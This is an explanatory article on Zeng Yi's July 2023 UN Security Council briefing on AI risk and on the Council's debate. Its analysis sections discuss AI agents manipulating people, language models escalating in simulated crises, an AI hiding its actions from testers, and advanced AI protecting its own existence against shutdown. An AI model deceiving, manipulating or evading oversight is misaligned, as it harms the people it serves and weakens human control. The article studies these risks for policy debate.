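# Zeng Yi's briefing to the first UN Security Council meeting on AI, July 2023

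## The meeting and the people who briefed it

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). Three people briefed the Council: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose name UN papers give in Western order as "Yi Zeng". Zeng said that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction, and suggested that the Council consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security. The fifteen members then made statements, and the meeting closed after a little over two hours without a decision. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), has the full text of the speeches, some in translation.

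### What the Security Council can do

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. In July 2023 those ten were Albania, Brazil, Ecuador, Gabon, Ghana, Japan, Malta, Mozambique, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can bind them in a way the General Assembly mostly cannot.

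Each member has one vote, and a decision needs nine in favour. On anything beyond procedure, any of the five permanent members can also veto a draft by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain, and the draft still passes if it has nine votes, as the United Nations' *Voting System* page explains. Vetoes on record understate the effect, because sponsors often drop a draft when they expect one. *The UN Security Council Handbook*, published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, calls this the "hidden" veto. A binding resolution on AI would therefore have to be at least tolerable to the United States, China and Russia.

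Resolutions are the Council's strongest instrument. It uses them to authorise peacekeeping missions, impose sanctions and permit the use of force. A presidential statement is also a formal decision but carries less weight. All fifteen members must agree on the text before the Council's president reads it out, so an elected member can hold it up as easily as a permanent one.

At a briefing, invited speakers inform the Council in public, and members may make statements afterwards. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), its current guide to working methods, adds little to that definition, and the Handbook described the format in much the same way in 2019. The Council invited Clark and Zeng under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, which lets it invite UN officials and other persons. Briefers have no vote, and members can ignore all their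 proposals.

An Arria-formula meeting is even less formal. In March 1992 Diego Arria, Venezuela's ambassador, wanted his colleagues to hear a Bosnian Croat priest who had seen the violence in Bosnia and Herzegovina. No existing format allowed such a person to brief members privately, so Arria invited them to coffee in the delegates' lounge. Any member can now call an Arria-formula meeting without the agreement of the rest, and some members stay away. It is not a formal meeting of the Council and usually produces no record or outcome, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meetings* (2020). The distinction between formal and Arria-formula meetings matters here because China and the United Kingdom can each claim to have brought AI to the Council first.

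The Council needs no new powers to create the working group Zeng proposed. Article 29 of the UN Charter lets it establish whatever subsidiary organs it considers necessary, and it already has several, including sanctions committees and an informal working group on its own documentation and procedure.

### How the meeting came about

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order, and the country holding it usually adds a few events of its own to the calendar. The United Kingdom held the presidency in July 2023, and Security Council Report's *Programme of Work for July 2023* (2023) lists a meeting on AI as one of the British presidency's three "signature events". Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, told reporters the meeting would be the Council's first discussion of AI, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Security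 Council President on Programme of Work for July*.

When the Council met, ChatGPT, which had made the newest AI familiar to the public, was less than eight months old. On 30 May, seven weeks before the meeting, several hundred researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) and other news outlets reported it the same day. In June, Guterres said that the alarm bells were "deafening" and that AI's own developers were ringing them loudest, according to LBC's *UK to host first UN Security Council meeting on threat of AI* (2023).

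The British government also had its own reasons for holding the meeting. It had published a white paper on regulating AI in March, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a global summit on AI safety for the autumn. Security Council Report's preview of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described the session as part of this wider campaign. The UK government's press release of 18 July, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation*, presented it as a forerunner of the summit. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired the meeting and promoted the summit in his national statement.

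Security Council Report's forecast of 2 July, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed Guterres, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By 14 July, Clark and Zeng had replaced Hassabis and Lee as the two outside experts. Neither the British letter of that date nor the verbatim record explains the change. The panel still had one person from a leading Western AI company and one from the Chinese AI world, but the latter was now a scholar at a state academy rather than a venture investor.

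According to the same forecast, no outcome was expected, so the lack of a resolution or statement on 18 July is not evidence of how members received Zeng's warning.

### What the British asked members to discuss

Presidencies usually circulate a concept note before such a meeting to give members a common starting point. Woodward (2023) circulated one in *Letter dated 14 July 2023*, issued as document S/2023/528. The three-page note opens by describing models that train on very large sets of unlabelled data, produce new text, images and speech, and can do many different tasks, whereas earlier systems did one.

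The section on opportunities is mostly about the UN's own operations. AI might monitor a ceasefire in real time and flag breaches, make mine clearance more accurate, help check compliance with sanctions, or let a mediator consult a large group of people in their local dialects. The UN refugee agency was already using statistics in Project Jetson to forecast where people would be forced from their homes.

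The British note begins its discussion of risk with a warning from "many leading experts" that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", could endanger humanity. It then turns briefly to nearer dangers, including cyberattacks, the design of weapons of mass destruction, and the hijacking of insecure AI systems. It gives the most space to disinformation, citing a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said that false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety.

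Woodward closed with three questions for members:

- How can they promote safe and responsible AI development for the sake of peace and security, while seizing what it offers for sustainable development?
- How can AI improve the UN's peace and security tools, and what precautions might its effect on peace operations require?
- How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI worsens conflicts and instability?

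The note mentions the possible danger to humanity in one sentence near the top of its risk section, but none of the three questions returns to it. The note does not mention autonomous weapons, which took up a good part of several members' speeches. It proposes a modest role for the Council: championing useful applications, giving experts a platform, affirming international cooperation, and taking account of AI in relevant mandates and resolutions. It does not propose a treaty or a new body. Zeng's remarks on extinction therefore went well beyond what the presidency had asked about, although his working group proposal answered the third question fairly directly.

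### What the Council had already heard about technology

Before 2023 the Council had dealt with new technology mostly in connection with hacking, propaganda and equipment for peacekeepers. Resolution 2129 (2013) acknowledged that terrorists were using information technology to incite, recruit, raise funds and plan attacks. From 2016, members including Senegal, Spain, Ukraine, Estonia and Indonesia organised informal meetings on cybersecurity. By May 2022 members had held eight Arria-formula meetings on cybersecurity and related matters, according to Security Council Report's *Technology and Security* (2022). The Council had also held two formal meetings, one on cybersecurity in June 2021 and one on technology and peacekeeping that August. India presided over the second and secured a presidential statement that praised technology as a "force multiplier" for peacekeeping missions.

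AI came up by name at an Arria-formula meeting on 17 May 2021. China organised it with fellow Council members Kenya and Mexico, in cooperation with Egypt, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The subject was "emerging technologies", which the organisers said included AI, digital technology, biotechnology and material technology. They warned of military use, especially by terrorists, and proposed that the Council give such technologies more attention across its agenda, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021). The expected speakers were two senior UN officials, including the head of disarmament affairs, and Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

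States disagreed there along lines that would reappear two years later. Roberts, in *The UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*, identified three disputes. Some governments thought only states should make technology policy, while others wanted to involve companies, researchers and civil society. Poorer countries feared that the few states with advanced weapons would in effect write the rules for using them. States also disagreed about whether harms to privacy and free expression belonged in a discussion of international security, alongside new weapons and better-armed extremists. Russia took no part. Roberts did find agreement that AI and drones could help peacekeepers, and that the Council would return to the subject.

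The United States, as Council president in May 2022, moved a related discussion into the formal chamber with a briefing on "technology and security". Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, called the benefits of digital technologies for peace and security "manifold" but warned that they could also make conflicts worse, according to the UN's *Political Affairs Chief Spells Out Double-edged Nature of Digital Technologies*. The other two speakers were Nanjala Nyabola, who worked on online freedom of expression, and Dirk Druet, an academic who had studied the use of digital tools in peacekeeping. Judging from the American plans for the session, the main concerns were disinformation, internet access and the UN's own use of data. The session was not yet about the kind of AI that became familiar after ChatGPT.

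According to the verbatim record, Guterres thanked the British for convening "the first debate" on AI ever held in the Security Council, while China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that his country's meeting in 2021 had first brought emerging technologies such as AI to the Council's attention. These claims are compatible because an Arria-formula meeting, like the one in 2021, is not a meeting of the Council. The British meeting was the first with an official record, and the first on AI alone. The Council held it under the general heading "Maintenance of international peace and security" and did not give AI its own agenda item. It had used the same heading in 2022, as the UN Security Council's *S/PV.9039* (2022) shows.

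### The three briefers

António Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, became Secretary-General in 2017 and raised AI before the General Assembly that year. At the time of the meeting, he was assembling an advisory board on AI and was about to publish a policy brief with recommendations on its military use. He was the only one of the three briefers representing an institution that would have to carry out anything the members agreed.

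Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, worked on policy at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before helping to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude and in 2023 was one of a handful of companies building the most capable AI models. Clark was asking governments to supervise an industry his own firm competed in, and he told the Council that Claude was one of the systems "being developed by corporate interests".

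Zeng Yi was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where he directed the laboratory for brain-inspired AI. One of his group's projects, the Brain-inspired Cognitive Engine, uses spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons pass on brief pulses, much as biological neurons do, rather than the continuous numbers used in the networks behind ChatGPT. Zeng criticized large chatbots at the Council, and his own research took a different approach to building intelligence from that of the companies that make them.

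Zeng also worked in ethics and policy, and by mid-2023 he headed the academy's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and a Center for Long-term AI. *Yi Zeng*, a biography from the Cambridge-based Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also lists a seat on China's national committee for AI governance and places in expert groups at the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The UNESCO group drafted the recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 of the agency's member states adopted, so Zeng had some experience of getting governments to agree on a text about AI. He joined the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI only after the Council meeting.

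Zeng's concern about extinction from AI was public by the end of May. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and its list of signatories includes "Yi Zeng" with his laboratory post. He had signed by 31 May, when TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named him as one of the three. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Zeng also signed the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes. Six weeks before he addressed the Council, Zeng (2023) proposed a "Global AI Safety Committee" in which every country would take part, in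 *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*.

Zeng was not speaking for the Chinese government. He began by saying that he would share "my personal view", and the president had introduced him by his institute, without mentioning China's delegation. Zhang Jun presented China's position after the British, Japanese, Mozambican and Emirati representatives had spoken, and he thanked both Zeng and Clark for their insights. Zeng still had ties to the state, as he worked at a state academy and advised the government on AI. The day after the meeting, *Global Times*, a newspaper of the Communist Party's press group, published the text of his speech. His research centre, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, noted this when it republished the text as *AI for the good of international peace and security*. Publication in *Global Times* makes it unlikely that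 the authorities found the speech embarrassing, but it is weak evidence that they agreed with it.

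## What Zeng argued, and how well the argument holds

Zeng started with what AI could do for peace. His group had found that most work applying AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals was in education and health care, and very little was in biodiversity, climate action or peace. He wanted governments to work together on those neglected subjects and to distinguish AI for peace from military AI, although he called the two closely related. He said AI for peace would identify disinformation and misunderstandings between countries and defend computer networks, rather than create disinformation or attack networks.

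His example was his own group's "AI-enabled culture-interaction engine", which finds similarities and differences among UNESCO's World Heritage Sites. Zeng concluded from it that people are less divided by culture than they may think, according to the UN Security Council's verbatim record. He offered no evidence that this makes governments less likely to fight, and countries that share much of their culture have often gone to war with each other. His distinction between military and peaceful AI is also hard to enforce because it depends on purpose, and the same software can find security flaws in a network for its defenders or for an attacker.

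### Tools without understanding

Most of the briefing depends on a claim about what current AI is. Zeng said that today's systems, including generative AI, process information and "seem intelligent but have no real understanding", so people cannot trust them as responsible agents in making decisions. He drew several limits from this:

- AI should not directly make life-and-death decisions.
- AI should not automate diplomacy, especially negotiations between countries.
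- AI should never pretend to be human. Zeng objected to chatbots that produce phrases like "I think", because there is no "I" in the model.
- People must keep adequate, effective and responsible control of all AI-enabled weapons, and states must stop such weapons from spreading.
- People should always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

He added that human control must not overload the people exercising it. An officer who has to approve more machine recommendations than anyone could weigh has only nominal control. He also told the Council about a boy who had asked him whether an AI-assisted nuclear bomb could save the Earth from an asteroid. Zeng thought the idea scientifically doubtful and very risky, but still better than using AI to help people attack each other with nuclear weapons.

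If trusting a system means expecting correct answers from it, events since 2023 have gone against Zeng's claim that a lack of understanding makes a system untrustworthy. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with the company's model Claude. If Claude has no real understanding, then a system without it can still do much of the work of solving a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years.

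The best reply on Zeng's behalf is that nobody had to trust Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a mistake would have shown up regardless of what Claude understood. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the people who work on Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day after its release. Commanders and negotiators have no comparable way to check a decision. They may learn that it was wrong only after people have died, and sometimes they never learn.

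Trust can also mean being able to hold someone responsible, which is a much better basis for Zeng's limits. A court can try an officer and voters can remove a government, but neither can do the same to a model, even one that understood what it was doing. An opponent could answer that if AI became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, keeping the decision with people would lead to more deaths. Zeng's position partly allows for this, since he accepted generative AI as an assistant and objected to it replacing human judgment. But a person who always follows the assistant's advice isn't deciding much, and Zeng did not say how to prevent that.

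His later work shows how demanding his idea of "understanding" is. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that understanding comes from thinking, and that a machine can think only if its builders give it a sense of self. By that standard, no exam score or theorem would show that a machine understands, so the Riemann proof doesn't refute Zeng. But his claim then gives the Council very little information about what AI systems can do, which it would need to judge the danger.

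### Diplomacy by machine

Zeng's reason for keeping AI out of negotiations differs between the two versions of his speech. In the verbatim record, he says AI might exploit and amplify human weaknesses "such as deception and distrust", and so create catastrophic risks. In the text republished by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, he says only that automated diplomacy "could be catastrophic for mankind". The UN's same-day press release, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, also includes the longer reason, so he almost certainly gave it at the meeting.

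Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested language models in simulated crises in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional countries, choosing actions ranging from talks to nuclear strikes over 14 turns. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral scenario with no initial conflict. All five models showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. The simulated countries tended to enter arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Some of the explanations the models gave for their choices were based on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

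This supports Zeng's advice, and an arms race is a fair example of amplified distrust. It gives weaker support to his idea that AI would exploit human weaknesses, because the simulations had no human diplomats to exploit. The simulations also had no human players for comparison, and human governments get into arms races too. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how often the systems of 2026 would escalate.

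### The extinction warning in two versions

Zeng gave his warning about extinction in two long sentences. According to the verbatim record, he first said that both near-term and long-term AI carry this risk "simply because" people have found no protection against the possibility that AI can exploit their weaknesses. He then raised superintelligence, a possible future AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a further long-term problem. The text published the next day separates the short-term reason, that AI could exploit human weaknesses, from the long-term one, that superintelligence would have no reason to protect people. It also includes a warning about AI "replacing" humankind, a word that isn't in the verbatim record.

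The record refers only to the possibility that AI can exploit people, while the published text and the press release's direct quotation refer to "AI's utilization" of human weakness, as if this were already happening. The UN's editors may have softened the claim while correcting Zeng's English.

The near-term argument has three premises:

1. AI can exploit human weaknesses.
2. People have not found a way to protect themselves from this.
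3. An AI that did this would not know what humans, life and death are.

Zeng concluded that near-term AI carries a risk of human extinction.

There is now good evidence for the first premise. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Some had a neutral agent, some had one with a hidden manipulative aim, and the rest had one with the same aim that also used established psychological strategies. The table gives the percentage of each group who shifted towards harmful options.

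| Agent | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with psychological strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The manipulative aim alone added 26.5 percentage points for financial decisions and 29.5 for emotional ones, and the psychological strategies added nothing further. So an AI can lead people into bad choices without being given those strategies. But the researchers gave the agents their hidden aims, so the trial doesn't show that AI systems manipulate people unprompted. The decisions were also imaginary, and real money or a real quarrel might make people more careful, or easier to manipulate. The researchers also screened out people at particular risk. The harms the trial considered, such as a bad purchase, are far smaller than human extinction.

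The second premise was reasonable in 2023, and researchers have since begun working on protection. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. A developer would need both measurements, since a model might use manipulative cues without effect or influence people without obvious ones. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests whether an interface that reveals manipulation during a conversation can reduce its effect on the user's beliefs. This is early work, and an on-screen warning can't protect users from someone who controls the software and wants to deceive them.

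Zeng's third premise answers the objection that a tool that is "not truly intelligent" could not threaten humanity. A virus understands nothing and can still kill millions of people. Zeng seems to mean that an AI with no idea of what death is would have no reason of its own to stop. His undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, combine the two ideas, describing machine intelligence that only seems intelligent and "may be Very Risky". The ideas are consistent, but the premise removes only one possible restraint and doesn't explain how a manipulative AI would come to kill everyone.

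### From manipulation to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, worked through what it would take for AI to cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he described how his team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that AI could not conclusively threaten humanity with extinction. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

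They thought nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus of the world's warheads. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They also found that a few hundred megatons of extremely potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could arrange their production without anyone stopping it.

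According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as an objective, gained control of the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help and hid what it was doing, and kept going after society collapsed. Zeng's near-term argument addresses only persuasion. His premise about life and death even counts against the first requirement, since an AI that doesn't know what death is could hardly make extinction its objective. Vermeer also concluded that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident.

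A person could supply the objective instead. Zeng warned that people were very likely to abuse AI weapons technology, and a murderous group with a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't need the AI to understand anything. The group would still need control of physical systems and some way to kill any survivors. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that Vermeer makes extinction look too hard to cause, because an AI that had control over people could order some of them to kill the rest, with ordinary weapons and as much time as it liked. This is a serious objection, but it assumes that people have already lost control, and Zeng gave no reason to think that near-term AI could bring this about.

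Zeng's later work supplies more of the chain of events missing from the briefing. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, divides an AI-caused catastrophe into three stages: a trigger, a failure of the AI system, and escalation to harm on a huge scale. It proposes filtering out dangerous triggers, reacting quickly to failures, and putting barriers in the way of escalation. One of its proposed red lines would bar AI from bypassing or misleading human oversight, and another would bar it from helping anyone manipulate whole populations without consent. The paper gives governments much more to act on than the briefing did, but it describes only the general form of a catastrophe and doesn't show that a current system could cause one.

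The near-term argument therefore supports a warning about manipulation, and perhaps about dangerous mistakes in a crisis. These risks are serious enough to concern the Security Council, but they fall well short of extinction. Zeng now seems less worried about the near term. In interview excerpts published by China Daily as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he said that developers could properly handle short-term risks by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models, and that the "real challenge" was superintelligence.

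### Why would a superintelligence protect people?

Zeng stated two premises for his long-term argument: people have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and finding a solution may take decades. The argument also requires that a superintelligence be too powerful for people to stop, and that it arrive before the solution. Zeng didn't defend either of these additional premises at the Council. The first is fairly plausible given what "superintelligence" means, but the second depends on when superintelligence arrives, and he gave no date.

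The main objection is that a superintelligence wouldn't need a reason to protect people if developers could build it with human welfare as its goal. It would protect them because that was its goal, much as most parents look after their children without first asking for an argument. Zeng himself sometimes describes the danger in terms of goals. In the 2026 interview, he said that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could grow into catastrophe. This description makes the problem one of alignment, meaning how to get AI systems to act on the goals and values people intend.

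He would probably reply that a superintelligence need not keep the goals its makers gave it. His slides list an AI that evolves "to change its goal" among the long-term risks, and according to the 2025 co-alignment paper, there is no logical reason for a superintelligence to stay with conventional human values. If it can reconsider its goals, people would want it to have reasons to keep the ones that protect them. But a superintelligence would have to judge any change of goals by some standard. If it already cared about people, it would have a strong reason not to turn itself into something that didn't. The starting goals are therefore very important, though they might not last, especially if further training or a fault changed them.

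Good goals may also be hard to specify. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it wanted to follow them. For example, "protect humankind" does not specify how much freedom people should keep. So Zeng was right that nobody had solved the problem, although "practical reasons" is an odd term for what is missing. If he meant that people should make themselves useful to a superintelligence, it would protect them only while they remained useful. His research suggests that he meant moral reasons.

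### Zeng's research on living with AI

Zeng told the Council that "preliminary research" suggested people might need to change how they treat each other, other species and the environment. He didn't name a paper, but the most likely source is *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which he had drafted with Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun that January. He had already presented "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis" as one possible vision for the technology in his slides for a November 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*.

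The 2023 principles describe an imagined society of humans, animals, plants and several kinds of artificial life. They warn that if people cannot live in harmony with existing species, future intelligent life is less likely to live in harmony with people. Under the principles, people should not do to other forms of life what they wouldn't want done to themselves, and advanced AI should not harm humans and should match or exceed them in empathy and altruism.

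These are ethical proposals, and the drafters report no experiment on whether kinder treatment of animals would lead to kinder AI. The 2025 paper suggests that it could, because developers train AI on human data, so the way people treat each other and nature might influence how a superintelligence treats them. That is plausible for systems that learn from human writing, but such systems also learn from moral criticism of cruelty, and Zeng and colleagues themselves want a superintelligence to discard human selfishness. It is unclear whether human cruelty or the criticism of it would influence such a system more.

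The principles also predicted that superintelligence would surpass people in empathy and altruism, because it would surpass them in every cognitive ability. This confuses understanding people with caring about them. A swindler can read a victim's feelings well without caring about the victim. The 2025 paper recognises that an AI that can work out what others believe and want could use this ability to deceive them. By the 2026 interview, Zeng was asking what would happen if superintelligence turned out "super-malevolent".

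The paper proposes "super co-alignment", in which people and superintelligent AI would jointly shape a shared set of values. People would oversee AI from outside, keep the final say, and use automated tools to find and correct misaligned values. Developers would also give AI a sense of self and build empathy on top of it, starting while AI is still controllable. The paper cites early experiments in which agents with models of empathy put others' interests before their own in dilemmas, but these are far from showing that the approach would work in a system that could outwit its supervisors.

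This programme is in tension with Zeng's complaint about chatbots that say "I", though the two don't strictly contradict each other, since he thinks present models have no self and future ones should. But an AI with a self could have interests that conflict with people's. Under the 2023 principles, advanced AI should protect its own existence, provided it doesn't endanger others, and the 2025 paper predicts that it will ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. A system that tries to preserve itself may be harder to switch off, so giving AI a self to make it moral could also make it harder to control.

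Co-alignment is also the closest Zeng has come to supplying the reason he told the Council was missing. The paper says that nothing guarantees harmony with superintelligence, but argues that if people and the AI came to hold the same values for living together, the AI would have "good reasons" to live in harmony with us. That is true almost by definition, because an AI that valued living in harmony with people would already have a reason to protect them. The difficulty is getting it to hold those values and checking that it isn't pretending, and the paper offers a research plan for doing so.

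## How the other briefers and the Council members compared

Zeng was the only speaker on 18 July to use the word "extinction". Guterres came closest to his warning, Clark talked mostly about other dangers, and only a few of the fifteen members mentioned extreme risk. Far more speakers shared Zeng's call for human control of weapons.

### Guterres and Clark

Guterres worried most about deliberate misuse. He said that terrorists, criminals or governments could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting UN peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. On extreme risk, he cited AI's creators, who had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). He didn't explain how such a catastrophe might happen, but he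 argued that the UN Charter's concern for future generations gives the organisation a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, including AI. If he was right, that mandate covers the superintelligence Zeng discussed, even if it is decades away.

Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN entity on AI and named three models for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research. He did not choose between them. He did point out that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world and leave very little trace, which is a reason to doubt the atomic agency as a model. His advisory board would report on the options by the end of the year. He also wanted a treaty by 2026 banning lethal autonomous weapons that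 work without human control, and agreement that people must always keep control of nuclear weapons.

Clark mainly argued that governments cannot leave AI to companies. An AI system that helps scientists understand biology might also help someone make a biological weapon. Developers also don't understand the systems they build, so faults may appear only after release. He compared this to building engines without knowing the science of combustion. He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that people can buy and sell at the speed of a computer. A few companies make this labour, and selling it gives them political influence. In his post about the speech, *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, Clark (2023) named the technology's safety problems and this political power as the two central issues of AI in the 21st century.

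Clark proposed testing as the remedy. He said there were no standards for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, so companies knew more than the governments trying to regulate them. He warned that any failed approach would begin with "grand policy ideas" and no measurements to support them. Clark didn't say so, but this warning would apply to Guterres's entity if it began regulating before anyone could measure what AI systems do. ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), an Associated Press story, also mentions sceptics of this kind of regulation who think the cost of complying would push out smaller competitors.

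Tests could help settle part of Zeng's near-term argument, because researchers can measure whether a model manipulates people, as Google DeepMind later did. Tests would help less with superintelligence. Clark himself said that testing before release can miss problems, and a system able to outwit its testers could hide them.

| Question | Guterres | Clark | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Misuse, malfunctions and possibly existential risks | Misuse, unpredictable behaviour and the power of a few companies | Manipulation, abuse of weapons and human extinction |
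| How sure was he? | Sure of present harms; cited AI's creators on existential risk | Called the threats "potential" | Stated the extinction risk flatly, without a probability |
| Who should act? | Governments, with companies, scientists and civil society | Governments together, with more expertise of their own | All governments, with the Council setting an example |
| Which institution? | A new UN entity | None, but reliable systems for testing AI | A Council working group, within a wider UN framework |

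Zeng gave the most extreme warning but made a fairly small request. The Council could have set up a working group much faster than governments could negotiate a new agency, but a group that only advised the Council would be a weak defence against extinction.

### The members on extreme risk

Manuel Gonçalves, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, made the most specific proposal. He said that fears of AI advancing too fast to remain "safely controllable" were warranted, and that governments should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. The UN press release omitted the "if" and reported him as noting "credible evidence" of a real risk, but in the Security Council's verbatim record he left open whether such evidence existed. He did not treat Zeng's briefing as such evidence, and he didn't say what would count as credible evidence.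 This is a problem because convincing evidence of a hostile superintelligence might arrive too late for anyone to negotiate a treaty.

Hernán Pérez Loose of Ecuador came closest to Zeng's long-term argument. He told the Council that AI researchers speak of the problem of alignment, which he described as ensuring that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". He said Einstein, Oppenheimer and von Neumann had faced the same question. He wanted a legally binding international framework for AI and, unlike Gonçalves, did not propose waiting for new evidence.

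Ferit Hoxha of Albania distanced himself more from warnings about risks to civilisation, attributing them to "some, more alarmist" voices. But he also said the speed of AI's development raised serious questions, "and rightly", since even the engineers who design the models often don't fully understand how the models produce their results. Zhang Jun of China did not mention existential risk, but he wanted people to be able to press "the pause button at critical moments".

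Other members talked about large disasters people might cause with AI. Sérgio França Danese of Brazil wanted a "very stern warning" about AI and weapons of mass destruction, citing news that AI-assisted systems could develop new poisons within hours. Harold Agyeman of Ghana said the world must not repeat the risks it had created with earlier technologies capable of global disaster.

Nobody disputed or endorsed Zeng's extinction warning. This is weak evidence of what governments thought, because at least some members had prepared their speeches before they heard him. For example, França Danese read out a paragraph written by ChatGPT, and Gonçalves said that only humans had written his speech.

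### Was the Council the right place?

Dmitry Polyanskiy of Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI. He said the British concept note contained no concrete argument linking AI to international peace and security, and that specialised groups were already discussing autonomous weapons and information security. He had also asked an AI system whether AI was a threat to international peace and security. It replied that AI could pose "certain threats", through cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, but could also have a positive impact. Polyanskiy concluded that attempts to establish a general link were "somewhat artificial" and that the AI system's answer supported this, but the answer he read out is better evidence for the British view.

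Russia also opposed any supranational oversight body for AI, which would rule out a version of Guterres's entity with real powers over states. This objection hardly applies to Zeng's working group, which would only have advised the Council, but Polyanskiy's complaint about duplicating other groups' work does apply.

Brazil and Ghana were concerned about which countries would take part in discussions of AI. Brazil's França Danese thought it "premature" to treat a mostly civilian technology primarily as a security matter, and he preferred the General Assembly for long-term discussion. Ghana's Agyeman said that the wider UN membership had an equal stake in the principles governing AI. Neither wanted the Council to ignore the subject, but their point raises a problem for Zeng. He wanted a framework that left no one behind, while a working group of the Council's fifteen members would leave out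 178 of the UN's 193 member states.

Pascale Baeriswyl of Switzerland and Vanessa Frazier of Malta made the fullest case for a Council role. Baeriswyl said the Council had a responsibility to monitor AI "proactively", guided by the General Assembly's work on the law, which partly addresses Brazil's concern. Frazier saw an "important anticipatory role" for the Council in watching developments closely and dealing with threats in time, though neither she nor Baeriswyl said who would do the monitoring.

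Five more members saw work for the Council:

- Hoxha wanted it involved in standards for how states use AI and in assessing the risks.
- Jeffrey DeLaurentis of the United States welcomed further discussion of when and how to act against misuse.
- Cleverly said AI would affect the Council's work, including on deterrence and weapons of mass destruction.
- Zhang suggested in-depth studies of AI in conflicts.
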